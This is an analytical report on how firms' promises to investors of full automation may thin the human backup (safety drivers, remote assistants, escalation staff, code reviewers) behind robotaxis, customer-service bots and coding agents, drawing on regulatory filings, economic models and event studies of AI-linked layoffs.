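# How investor narratives about full automation shape the human backup of AI systems

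## What is human backup, and what do firms tell investors about removing it?

Firms that sell robotaxis, automated customer service and AI software engineers often tell investors that their products will do the work without people, while still paying people to step in when the products fail. Nate, a shopping app, is an extreme case. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Nate's founder promised venture capital firms that the app could make purchases "without human intervention". According to the office, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand, and the true automation rate was effectively zero.

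In most cases, the firm admits that people back up its automated system, and the dispute is over how many there are and what they can do. This human backup consists of the people who help, check or take over from the system when it fails or is unsure. It is one part of a safety architecture, the arrangement of software, people, procedures and fallback states that keeps a failure from causing harm. A firm can cut human backup and make up for it elsewhere in that arrangement, so fewer people need not mean less safety, and a headcount alone is weak evidence of how safe a system is. The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai described several parts of its arrangement to investors in its *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). Its cars carry duplicate hardware and software so that a car with a failed component can still drive to a secure spot. Remote assistants offer guidance, and ground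 crews reach a car in trouble within minutes, according to chief technology officer Tiancheng Lou.

### Forms of backup in three industries

The oldest form of backup for automated cars is the safety driver, who sits in the vehicle and can intervene. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes the job in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules. A test driver has to watch the road, how the vehicle steers and brakes, and how the automated system behaves, and must be able to take over the driving at once.

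When the safety driver leaves the car, the human backup usually works remotely, from a screen. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a car that continues to drive itself. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. A remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates in real time. SAE International does not count this as driving automation, since a person is still driving. The California DMV adopted both definitions after the industry complained that the agency's draft did not match them.

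American firms mostly claim to use remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports the answers of seven firms that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned in February 2026. Nearly all said their remote staff do not drive, but Tesla said its staff can, at up to 10 miles per hour.

In customer service, the equivalent is escalation, the transfer of a case from an automated agent to a person. The software may transfer a case because it cannot classify the request or lacks permission to grant it, such as a large refund, or the customer may ask for a human. Some firms give the worker a transcript and the account history, while at others the customer has to start over. A firm can lower its escalation rate by improving the agent or by making the option to ask for a human hard to find, and an outsider who sees only the rate cannot tell which has happened.

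People back up software agents at several points. A reviewer reads the agent's change before it joins the main body of code. An approver must consent before the agent does something with wide effects, such as releasing a new version to customers or deleting data. If a fault still gets through, engineers can roll back to the previous version. Lou said on the *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* that a coding agent can try, fail and correct itself several times, whereas a driving system has to be right the first time. This contrast is broadly fair, but rollback does not recover leaked customer records, and it only helps if somebody notices the fault.

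### Removed, moved or spread

When a firm announces that it needs fewer people, one of three things may have happened. The people may be gone because the system now handles cases they used to handle. They may still be working out of sight, as at the restaurant technology firm Presto, whose "non-intervention" rate left out order takers in the Philippines and India, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Or the firm may have assigned the same people to more machines.

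Investors presumably count only the disappearance of the work as automation. Spreading workers across more machines is harder to judge, because it can follow from a better machine or from a heavier load on each worker. Figures for delivery robots in Seoul show how to tell the two apart. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, relays them from Woowa Brothers, the company that runs the robots, by way of The Korea Times. One person now supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start, a roughly seven- to tenfold increase. Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of the original number. If each robot makes as many deliveries as before, each operator steps in about as often as before, so the spreading reflects a real technical gain. Had the intervention rate stayed the same, each operator would have had seven to ten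 times as much work.

The 99.2 percent in the title is a share of distance, so it leaves eight metres in every kilometre to a person. Rojas reports that interventions with such robots cluster at crosswalks, construction zones and sudden obstacles, so those eight metres are likely to be among the riskier ones.

### Five ways for backup to be thin

Backup is thin when it has too few people, too little time, information, skill or authority, or no reserve for a surge in demand. A firm can provide plenty of one and too little of another, so they need separate treatment.

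The staffing ratio is the number of machines or conversations for each backup worker on duty. Lou told analysts on Pony.ai's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that the company was on track for one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least four people on 40-hour weeks. A firm that counted all its backup employees would therefore report a much lower ratio than one that counted only workers on duty, even for the same operation.

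Response time runs from when the machine needs help to when useful help arrives. It includes the wait for a free worker, the network delay, and the seconds the worker needs to understand the scene. Most of the firms that answered Markey's office gave figures for the network delay. One-way averages ran from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility, an American operator, gave a worst case of 500. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers nearly seven metres in half a second. The office cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no established limit for remote assistance, where a delay matters less if the car is already stopped.

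A worker is of little use as a backup without both the information to see a problem and the authority to act on it. *Remote Back Seat Operators* gives the example of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car followed the unsafe advice, although the companies had assured the office that their cars would reject it.

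Skill is harder to measure, and public debate has focused on driving licences. Waymo's overseas assistants, about half of its remote workforce, must have a local licence but don't need an American one. A licence is a crude proxy for skill because it shows that someone once passed a test on some country's road rules, but very little about how well they can interpret a junction through a car's cameras.

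The last part of human backup is the reserve for surges. A firm can use average demand to staff an ordinary afternoon, but failures often share a cause, so many cars can need help at once. Guillaud (2026) recounts in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* how fireworks and traffic jams disrupted automated cars in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and how many cars ran out of battery in the jams and made them worse. At one assistant per 30 cars, a fleet of 3,000 has 100 assistants on duty. If a tenth of the fleet stops at once, each assistant has three cars to help, and any with flat batteries also have to wait for tow-truck drivers, who are in shorter supply.

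### Automation levels and the minimal risk condition

Robotaxi firms describe their products to investors using the SAE International levels, which run from 0 to 5. The levels divide the work of driving (steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to it) between the person and the system.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and supervises throughout. Tesla's Full Self-Driving in privately owned cars is Level 2 despite its name. At Level 4 the system does all of the driving and also performs the fallback, which is the response when something breaks or conditions exceed what it can handle. It does this only within an operational design domain, a set of conditions that may include particular districts, speeds or weather. A Level 5 system has no such restriction and can drive anywhere and in any conditions that an ordinary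 skilled driver could manage. A robotaxi confined to part of a city is therefore Level 4, however well it drives.

When a Level 4 car cannot continue, it must be able to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition allows the car to leave traffic and park, return to its depot, or halt in its lane. These differences matter a great deal to the people behind the car. Lou told investors that the public would not accept a car that "simply stops dead on a high-speed road to wait for rescue", and San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wants to forbid automated cars to stop in active bus lanes, Guillaud reports.

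The minimal risk condition is also the industry's main reason for treating remote staff as a convenience. If the car can always stop safely by itself, the assistant only gets the trip going again, and a shortage of assistants causes delays but doesn't affect safety. Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can reach a safe stop without advice. The school bus case raises another problem, because the car had advice, kept moving, and broke the law. The industry's argument seems sound when the car detects that it is stuck and has somewhere to pull over, but it is much weaker when the car makes a mistake without detecting it or blocks an ambulance.

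Manufacturers assign the automation levels that investors see in presentations. A level describes the intended division of roles, not performance, and Level 4 vehicles can still rely on a large remote workforce. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help for important functions.

### What investors read, and who answers for it

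A prospectus is the document a company uses to offer securities to the public. In the United States, it is part of a registration statement filed with the SEC. Liability is strictest for this filing, because buyers can sue the company over a material falsehood in it without proving intent. They can also sue directors and underwriters, who can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

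The annual report (Form 10-K for American companies) covers the business, its risks and its audited accounts, and the chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify it. An 8-K is a shorter report on a particular event, usually due within four business days. Companies also use it to publish press releases and slide decks, which they often "furnish" to the SEC rather than "file". Furnished material carries lighter liability, but the rules against fraud still apply.

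On an earnings call, executives read prepared remarks and then take analysts' questions. Pony.ai's calls, like most, open by referring to a safe harbour statement. American law shields a listed company's forecasts, such as "We expect one assistant per 30 cars by December", from many private lawsuits if meaningful warnings accompany them. It does not shield false statements of present fact, so both the company and the executive who makes the statement may have to answer for a claim such as "our system needs no human". Private firms like Nate file none of these documents when they pitch to venture capitalists, but fraud law also covers their slides.

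Companies are often franker in their risk factors, the section of a prospectus or annual report that lists what could go wrong, than in an investor presentation from the same month. The presentation is meant to raise money, while the lawyers who draft the risk factors have good reason to be cautious. The SEC requires companies to disclose material risks, an omission can lead to a lawsuit, and a specific warning helps protect the forecasts made elsewhere. Even so, companies tend to write that they "may" depend on human operators when they already do, and they seldom say how many.

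A prospectus or annual report is good evidence that a type of backup existed on a certain date and that the company thought it important enough to mention, but poor evidence of ratios or response times. The stricter liability does not guarantee the truth either, since the SEC found Presto's claim of "eliminating human order taking" in five registration statements. An 8-K presentation records the exact figure a firm chose to show investors and when, but an automation rate means little unless readers know which people the firm counted.

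Earnings calls are most useful as evidence of how executives talk about backup. On the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call*, Lou gave the target of one remote assistant per 30 cars under the heading of cost and operational efficiency, and chief financial officer Leo Wang listed remote assistance and ground support among the operating costs that the company had "optimized". Six months later, Lou presented the ground crews and the limits on what remote assistants may do as defences in a safety system. Both accounts can be true of the same workers, but neither can show whether Pony.ai met the target on a given night, or whether cost or safety decided the number.

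Internal messages are better sources on motives, but they usually become public only when a regulator or a court obtains them. Assessing workload requires the intervention rate, which made it possible to interpret the Seoul ratio. Markey's office asked all seven companies for that rate, and they all refused.

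## How could a story told to investors change the design of a system?

An investor narrative could reduce a system's human backup in four steps. Investors value a company on the margins they expect once it no longer pays people to do the work. Executives support that valuation by announcing dates and metrics, such as the year the cars will stop carrying safety drivers, or the share of calls the software will complete alone. Managers turn these into internal targets. Engineers and operations staff then change the system until it meets them.

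A company that has promised investors full automation can make its system appear less reliant on people in several ways. Many automated agents ask for help when their confidence falls below a threshold, so engineers can reduce the number of requests by lowering the threshold, even if the agent is no more competent than before. Operations managers can assign more cars or conversations to each worker. The people who compile the figures can also narrow the definition of an intervention, which leaves the safety architecture unchanged but hides part of it from outsiders.

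Economists have mostly studied these steps separately, in companies that had nothing to do with AI. The whole chain is therefore a hypothesis, though each step has some theory behind it.

### Expectations and the value of a company

A robotaxi company that loses money on every trip has no profits for investors to value, so investors have to imagine future ones. The sociologist Beckert (2016) calls such pictures of the future "fictional expectations" in *Fictional expectations and the crisis of contemporary capitalism*. He calls them fictional because people cannot know the future and so act as if a particular version of it were true, not because the expectations are false. Anyone whose income depends on people's decisions has a reason to influence which version they choose.

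Beckert's clearest example is a July 2012 speech in which Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Interest rates on Greek and Portuguese government debt immediately fell significantly, although nothing in either economy had changed. When enough investors believe a story, it can become what Beckert, borrowing from the economist André Orléan, calls a valuation convention, a shared belief about how to price a class of securities. For robotaxis, the convention might be that a fleet should be priced like a software business once nobody sits behind the wheel. Such a belief can be partly self-fulfilling, because the money it attracts pays for engineering.

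In *Narrative Economics*, the economist Shiller (2017) defines a narrative as a simple story or explanation that people like to repeat because it stirs emotion or serves their interests. "No driver" is easier to repeat than a table of intervention rates. But Shiller knew of no controlled experiment showing that narratives cause economic fluctuations, and he warned that outcomes may produce the stories. The same problem arises here, since a company whose cars improve will probably both talk more about automation and employ fewer assistants.

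Some statistical evidence links corporate narratives to real decisions. Flynn and Sastry (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Narratives*, used language-processing software to measure the narratives of American firms. Firms expanded after adopting optimistic narratives, even though the optimism did not predict how well they would do. In *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy* (2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund that The Daily Star reprinted, the same economists put the extra growth in hiring at 2.6 percentage points a year. They also found that excitement about AI seems to spread first among direct competitors. But these firms hired more people after telling an optimistic story, so the result supports the general mechanism but is not evidence about cuts to backup.

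### Catering to investors who think in categories

*A Catering Theory of Dividends* (Baker and Wurgler, 2002) offers a possible explanation for why executives would announce "no humans" instead of "fewer humans each year", though it is about dividends rather than automation. In the theory, some investors at times favour shares that pay dividends, for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects. This raises the price of those shares, and the price difference persists because traders who might bet against it face costs and risks. Managers cater to these investors by starting to pay dividends when dividend-paying shares trade at a premium, and by avoiding dividends when there is no premium.

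Baker and Wurgler measured the premium by comparing the ratio of market value to book value for dividend payers and non-payers. On its own, the previous year's premium explained 60 percent of the annual variation in the rate at which non-payers started paying dividends. They found that other explanations, including changes in profits and investment opportunities, did not account for the pattern.

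In Baker and Wurgler's catering theory, investors may group dividend payers together and focus less on whether a share yields three or four percent. If they group "driverless" companies in the same way, a robotaxi firm gains a lot by removing the driver and very little by raising the number of cars per remote assistant from 20 to 40. Firms catering to investors would then be under pressure to reach visible milestones and to keep the remaining workers out of sight. This is an extrapolation, because Baker and Wurgler did not study automation.

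A dividend also changes little about how a company operates. In *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, Polk and Sapienza tested whether catering affects real investment. They used discretionary accruals, the part of reported earnings that depends on managers' accounting judgements, as a sign of overpricing. Companies with higher discretionary accruals had abnormally high investment, and the link was stronger in companies that spent a lot on research or whose shares changed hands quickly. Companies with abnormally high investment later had low stock returns. AI companies often do a lot of research that outsiders struggle to assess, so they seem like good candidates for this kind of catering.

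*Rational Stock Market Catering* makes the fair objection that professionals manage much of the money in the market, and that a typical executive may be no more sophisticated than they are. An executive who promises a driverless fleet by next year may believe it. The promise can still change the system's design, because a sincere promise can become an internal target as easily as a cynical one.

### From a reported number to an internal target

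Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may sacrifice long-term results for short-term ones even if investors are not misled.

In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's earnings by an amount b, at a cost c(b) to next year's. They do it by skipping spending that would have paid off later. One of his examples is extra staff to look after clients, whose wages count against current profit while the customers' loyalty comes later. Outsiders cannot observe b. Managers keep borrowing from next year until

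c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

Here c′(b) is what the last borrowed dollar costs next year, and r is the discount rate on the company's shares. Managers put weight π on today's share price, which Stein models as the fraction of their shares they sell now. The last term, α, measures how strongly investors revise their forecasts when they see current earnings.

If r and π are both 10 percent and α is 0.5, managers will give up $1.83 next year to show one more dollar now. If they did not care about today's share price, they would give up no more than $1.10.

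Investors in the model expect the padding and subtract it. They would also subtract the same amount from an honest company's earnings, so a manager who stops padding makes the company look worse than it is. Stein compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each person gains by defecting. Real investors may also be easier to mislead than Stein's. In *Narrative Forecasts*, Chen, Montone and Pastor found that analysts revise their forecasts in line with managers' tone, especially in prepared presentations, and that these revisions lead to systematic errors.

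Human backup fits Stein's account of vulnerable spending. Remote assistants' wages are an operating cost, while much of the benefit is accidents that never happen. Investors also can't see whether a company has enough spare assistants for a night when unusually many systems need help. Stein also found that the pressure grows when a company has to raise money by issuing shares, as many young AI companies do.

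However, Stein also showed that the pressure is weaker at start-ups, because their current earnings reveal little about their future. If α were 0.1 in the example above, managers would stop at $1.34. But investors in start-ups extrapolate from other numbers, such as driverless miles or automation rates. Although Stein proved his result only for earnings, his reasoning should apply to any number that investors extrapolate from and managers can secretly improve.

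Staff in a company have several tasks, but their targets cover only some of them. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a firm's choice between growth and profit margins as this kind of multitasking problem, and argue that the choice interacts with what investors emphasise. An engineer whose bonus depends on reducing interventions per mile has a similar problem. The number rises when a car asks for help it did not need, but not when a car needs help and fails to ask. Making the car ask for help less often therefore improves the metric whether or not the help was needed, but does not make the car safer in either case.

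### When unchecked work pays the firm

Human backup can also shrink even if investors apply no pressure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls much faster than the cost of checking the result.

In the simple version of their model, the cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it keeps falling as computing power grows. The formula for the cost to verify a task does not include computing power. It is w × t / S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time before a mistake becomes apparent, and S is the expert's experience. The time t may be milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches, or years for a bad investment.

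A firm automates a task when a machine costs less than a worker, but it can check the result only if checking fits its budget. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone". This zone grows as computing gets cheaper. The supply of experienced checkers may shrink at the same time, because automation removes the junior work through which people become experts.

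The firm does not have to leave those tasks to people. In an extension of the model, it chooses the verification budget that minimises

cost of checking + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is the amount of work that agents do, s is the share that people can affordably verify, and τ measures how closely the agents follow human intentions. The important term is ℓ, which measures how much of the risk from unverified work reaches the firm's own accounts through lawsuits, insurance, regulation or lost reputation. As ℓ approaches zero, the firm cuts its checking to the feasible minimum.

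To illustrate the conflict of interest, suppose a human check costs $100 and catches every failure, one job in 100 fails, and each failure does $50,000 of damage. The check prevents $500 of expected damage per job, so it is well worth having. But if the firm pays for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss without the check is $50 per job. Skipping the check saves the firm $50 per job and leaves other people with an expected loss of $450.

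Several assumptions carry the result:

- Liability is weak. In the example, a firm that paid for all the damage would buy the check.
- Verification depends on human time and experience. Better monitoring tools that expose mistakes sooner would lower its cost, as Catalini and colleagues acknowledge.
- AI checkers share the blind spots of the agents they check. The model includes a large penalty for this but does not estimate its size. If the errors were mostly independent, machines could do much of the checking cheaply.
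- Unverified work adds nothing to useful output. This is too harsh for many services, since a robotaxi that completes a trip with nobody watching has still delivered its passenger.
- The core model takes the expert's wage and the verification budget as given. The firm chooses its budget only in the extension, which Catalini and colleagues sketch without a full formal treatment.

Weak liability matters most for the claim that the firm gains while others bear the risk. The claim that the problem will grow depends more on the limits of human checking and on machines' shared blind spots. Both claims apply more directly to code review than to remote assistance, where the worker usually responds to a help request from the car and does not inspect every decision.

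The firm in this model has no share price. If investors paid a premium for companies with fewer visible workers, the firm would have another reason to cut its verification budget. An outsider who saw only the cut could not tell how much of it came from weak liability and how much from the hope of a higher valuation.

### What backup costs per car

The wages at stake help separate the two motives. The table assumes that a backup worker costs $30 an hour and that each car needs cover 16 hours a day, year-round. It leaves out equipment, managers and other overheads.

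| Cars per worker | Annual labour cost per car | Saving from the previous row |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | $175,200 | |
| 3 | $58,400 | $116,800 |
| 40 | $4,380 | $54,020 |
| 80 | $2,190 | $2,190 |

Most of the saving comes from the first increases in the number of cars per worker. By the time one worker covers 40 cars, the firm has eliminated 97.5 percent of the original cost, and doubling that to 80 cars saves only another 1.25 percent. These percentages hold at any wage. Pony.ai's target of one remote assistant per 30 cars would cost $5,840 a year per car at the assumed wage, so the company would save little by raising the ratio further. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the General Motors robotaxi subsidiary Cruise, said in 2023 that reducing remote assistance much further would save little money.

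Labour cost alone gives a company little reason to cut its human backup below one assistant per 40 cars. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, going from one assistant per 40 cars to one per 80 would save about $6.6 million a year, and removing the remaining assistants would save the same again. At a discount rate of 10 percent, either saving would be worth about $66 million today if it lasted forever. If investors valued the company at $10 billion and a credible claim of "no humans" raised that value by 1 percent, the claim would be worth $100 million, though share prices may not respond to such claims at all.

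However, small savings add up in a large fleet. With 100,000 cars, going from 1:40 to 1:80 would save $219 million a year. A company that expects to reach that size might design for the higher ratio early.

### Rival explanations

The obvious alternative explanation for a staff cut is ordinary cost cutting, which may be healthy. Stein contrasts his theory with that of the economist Michael Jensen, who thought investor pressure disciplined managers who would otherwise spend money to suit themselves. On Jensen's view, a company with one assistant for every ten cars may just be overstaffed. Stein notes that companies cut both costs and investment after leveraged buyouts, in which the buyers borrow heavily to acquire them, and that both theories predict this. A staff cut under investor pressure therefore does not prove that the staff were needed.

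Competition can produce the same cut. If a rival lowers its fares, a robotaxi company may have to reduce its costs regardless of what it has told investors. Competition can also spread the narrative. Shiller argues that when competitors manipulate customers and have driven profits down to normal levels, a company that refuses to do the same may go bankrupt. Companies that compete for investors' money may face similar pressure to match each other's promises. In that case, competition is part of how the narrative affects companies, and it makes little sense to treat the two as separate causes.

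Better technology is the most benign explanation for having fewer people back up each machine. Each operator of Seoul's delivery robots now supervises many more machines than at the start, but the robots also need help far less often, which is enough to explain the change without investor psychology. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, a firm also spends less on verification as its agents become more reliable, because each unchecked job then does less harm.

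Concern for reputation has the opposite effect. A robotaxi company can lose its permit and its customers' trust after a single widely reported injury, so it may want more backup than the law requires. In the model, this concern raises ℓ, and a larger deployment also strengthens the incentive to verify because the company has more to lose. Concern for reputation should protect best against failures that the public can see and trace to the company, such as a car blocking an ambulance. It protects less against a software flaw that surfaces years later, when the executives who approved the software may have left.

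### The four tests

Four questions help to judge whether an investor narrative, and not one of these other causes, changed a design:

1. Did the promise precede the change?
2. Did the change improve the metric shown to investors?
3. Was the direct saving too small to explain it?
4. Do documents or witnesses state the reason?

A promise to investors can have caused a design change only if it came before the decision to make that change. A promise made before the launch may still have come too late, because an executive may announce on an earnings call what engineers decided months earlier. The date of the first internal plan is therefore better evidence than the date of the launch.

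Evidence that a company changed its system to suit a metric is strongest when the metric improved while numbers that investors did not see got worse. For example, a company can improve its intervention rate by lowering the level of confidence below which its cars ask for help. An increase in cars stopping in traffic over the same months would suggest that it made the change for the sake of the metric.

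The size of the saving helps to show whether cost cutting could explain a change in staffing. At the assumed wage, replacing the safety driver in every car with one remote assistant per 40 cars saves $170,820 a year per car, which is enough to explain the change without the investor narrative. Going from one assistant per 40 cars to one per 80 saves too little in a small fleet to explain the change, but might save enough in a very large one. Even when the saving is too small, the reason could be better technology of the kind seen in Seoul, so testing for the narrative's influence requires the intervention rate as well as the wage bill.

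Documents and testimony are the most direct evidence of motive, and the hardest to get. Stein points out that managers trying to support the share price are most likely to cut spending that accounts do not show clearly, so a clean set of accounts proves little. Internal messages linking a staffing decision to an upcoming investor presentation would be much stronger evidence. Without them, a company that passes the other three tests may simply have been copying a rival.

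## Do investors reward firms for removing people?

Unless investors pay a premium for a claim of "no humans," the claim can't be worth more to a robotaxi company than the wages saved by removing people. The closest evidence comes from layoffs that companies attributed to AI. On average, those companies' shares barely moved or fell.

### How an event study works

Economists measure the effect of an announcement on a share price with an event study, which compares the share's actual return with the return it would probably have had anyway. *Quantitative Methods in Finance*, a 2026 text that applies the method to fines on banks, defines the abnormal return of company i on day t as

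AR = Rᵢ − α − β × Rₘ

Here Rᵢ is the company's return that day and Rₘ is the return of the whole market. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's usual return when the market is flat. If α is zero and β is 1.5, the share should rise 1.5 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent. If the share rises 6 percent instead, the abnormal return is 4.5 percent.

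Researchers estimate α and β from earlier trading days so that the event does not distort them. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* uses about a year of data. *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026), a study of online messages about companies accused of fraud, uses 120 trading days, ending ten days before the period being studied. Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over an event window, such as the day before the announcement through the day after. A longer window catches slow reactions but also includes more unrelated news.

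One company's gain after a layoff proves little because share prices move a lot without any announcement. Suppose abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2.5 percent a day. Over three days the standard deviation is about 4.3 percent, so a 4.5 percent gain would be unremarkable. Averaging across companies removes much of this noise. With 23 unrelated announcements, the standard error of the average is 0.9 percentage points, and with 300 it is 0.25. A 20 percent jump would be too large to be noise, but other news from the same days could still explain it.

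Even a real rise in a firm's share price might reflect the money saved rather than investors' enthusiasm for full automation. For a $10 billion robotaxi company with 3,000 cars, the saving from doubling the number of cars per assistant from 40 to 80 is worth about 0.66 percent of the company's value, so its shares should rise by roughly that much when investors find out. Only a larger rise would support the catering theory, in which managers supply whatever investors currently overpay for.

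### Share prices after AI-linked layoffs

Companies have only recently begun to blame AI for layoffs in large numbers. In October 2025, about one in nine companies did so, according to *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). *AI Layoffs Already Have Surpassed Last Year's Total* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted more than 87,000 layoffs tied to AI in 2026 by early June, more than in all of 2025.

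Clifford (2025) explains in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* that investors used to welcome layoffs that were part of a strategic restructuring and sell the shares of companies that cut staff because sales were falling. But Goldman Sachs analysts found that most of the recent increase in layoff announcements came from companies that gave benign reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation, and that these companies' shares still fell by an average of 2 percent.

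The analysts say the 2 percent fall happened because investors did not believe the companies. These companies' capital spending, debt and interest costs had grown faster than those of others in their industries, and their profits had grown more slowly. Investors may therefore have been reacting to signs of financial trouble and not to automation. Clifford does not give the number of companies or the event window, so it is hard to judge how precise the 2 percent figure is.

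Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by listed American companies over five years (Ma, 2026, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*). The average stock return after AI-linked layoffs was close to zero, and more than half of the reactions were negative or close to zero. Their earlier work found that announcing AI investment did not consistently raise share prices either.

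This is the best evidence against a large average reward, though it cannot rule out a small one. Ma's article does not state the event window or the margin of error, and for a $10 billion company even half a percent would be $50 million. The result is also consistent with a clear rise in the shares of a sizeable minority of companies.

In May 2026, CNBC published a comparison of 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI, which the Taiwanese news site TechNews relayed in *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026). The companies were described as members of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to Briefs.co's *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading Lower* (2026), 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price on 15 May. Those 13 had fallen by an average of about 25 percent.

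These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. A coin tossed 23 times will land heads at least 13 times about a third of the time. The 25 percent average also leaves out the other ten companies, and if their shares rose by an average of 32.5 percent, the whole group broke even. The comparison also doesn't subtract the market's return, and it covers a different length of time for each company, from its announcement to 15 May, so it is not an event study.

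One of the steepest falls that Briefs.co lists is 54 percent, at Fiverr, which is not in the S&P 500. Fiverr runs a marketplace for freelancers, whose work AI may replace, so its shares could have fallen without any layoffs. CNBC's figures refute the idea that AI-linked layoffs reliably lift share prices, but they are poor evidence that investors punish such layoffs.

Investors may care about layoffs even if the average reaction is near zero, because event studies capture only the part of the news that surprises them. Fortune (2026) describes "forever layoffs" that come in repeated waves, such as Amazon's staff cuts in January after a restructuring in October. If investors already expected the January cuts, any reward for them was in the share price before the announcement.

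### Block's jump

Ma names Block, the American financial technology company, as an exception. Its shares jumped when it announced that it would cut staff because of AI. However, Block made the announcement in February 2026 together with its quarterly results, so both pieces of news fall into the same event window and the method cannot separate their effects.

This problem is common because companies often announce staffing decisions on the day they report results. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, announced plans to cut fewer than 4,000 jobs on the same day it reported record quarterly revenue. A researcher could roughly estimate what the layoff added by comparing such companies with others that reported equally good results and kept their staff. But a good match for Block would be hard to find, since few companies of its size have made a similar announcement.

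### Cuts made in anticipation

Investors have some reason to doubt that AI has already replaced the people who are leaving. Ma cites a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in which about 90 percent of executives believed AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, only 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit. Angelo (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of those companies, 80 percent had reduced their workforce, but the cuts did not correlate with a higher return on investment.

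Many companies, then, have probably cut staff because of what they expect AI to do. Ma found that some laid people off to free up money before spending heavily on AI. AP's *From Cisco to Block, more companies are pointing to AI* similarly describes businesses that announced cuts as they redirected money, even where AI was not directly replacing people. Such a company can truthfully say its layoffs are connected with AI, even if the software can't do the laid-off workers' jobs.

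Employment may even have grown at companies that adopted AI intensively, by 10 percent according to The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs*. The adoption may not have caused the hiring, because companies that were already growing may have had more money to spend on AI. Still, the figure does not fit the claim that using AI requires a smaller workforce.

Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, reports that 55 percent of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, according to the research firm Forrester. Forrester forecasts that employers will quietly reverse half of those layoffs by hiring offshore or at lower wages. If the forecast is right, investors will have heard about the layoffs but not about many of the replacements, much as Presto's reported rate left out its overseas order takers.

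### From layoffs to driverless cars

Office layoffs are an imperfect guide to how investors react when a company removes safety drivers. A layoff may reveal that the company is short of money, which pushes the share price down. Running cars without safety drivers shows that the company trusts its technology enough to accept the risk, which is good news for investors even apart from any savings on wages. Shares could therefore rise after a driverless launch even though they do not rise after layoffs, and the rise would reflect technical progress as well as any reward for removing people.

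Event studies of other AI news suggest that investors pay attention to who gains from the technology. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranks companies by "AI beta", the sensitivity of their shares to a factor representing AI's progress. It uses weekly data on AI consumption from January 2024 to April 2026, a period in which shares with a high AI beta had high returns. Abnormal returns around major model releases also support the view that AI beta captures sensitivity to important advances. But these findings don't show that investors reward firms for removing workers, because a company such as a chipmaker can benefit from AI while hiring thousands of people.

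Automation can also hurt companies that sell the work being automated. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) measures abnormal returns over three days around news about AI agents in early 2026. Around 24 February, share prices fell most sharply among the companies whose revenue the technology most directly threatened. The study presents this result as exploratory, and caution is warranted because trading volume roughly doubled among both service vendors and the control group, so something other than the agent news may have been affecting the market. If the result holds, a call-centre contractor that replaces its staff with software might save on wages and still lose value, because its clients could buy the same software themselves.

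Changes in the staffing ratio are even harder to study. Companies rarely announce that each remote assistant now covers 80 cars instead of 40, so researchers usually have no event date from which to measure the market's reaction. Investors would have to reward the change later, when it improved margins or allowed the company to make a new claim about automation.

### Private companies and subsidiaries

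Private companies have no daily share price, which rules out an ordinary event study. A few investors negotiate the valuation each time the company raises money, using figures the public does not see. If a start-up promises full automation and its next funding round doubles its valuation, the promise may have helped, but so may new customers, better software or general enthusiasm for AI. Start-ups also seldom publicise the rounds they failed to close, so the visible deals make investors look more generous than they are.

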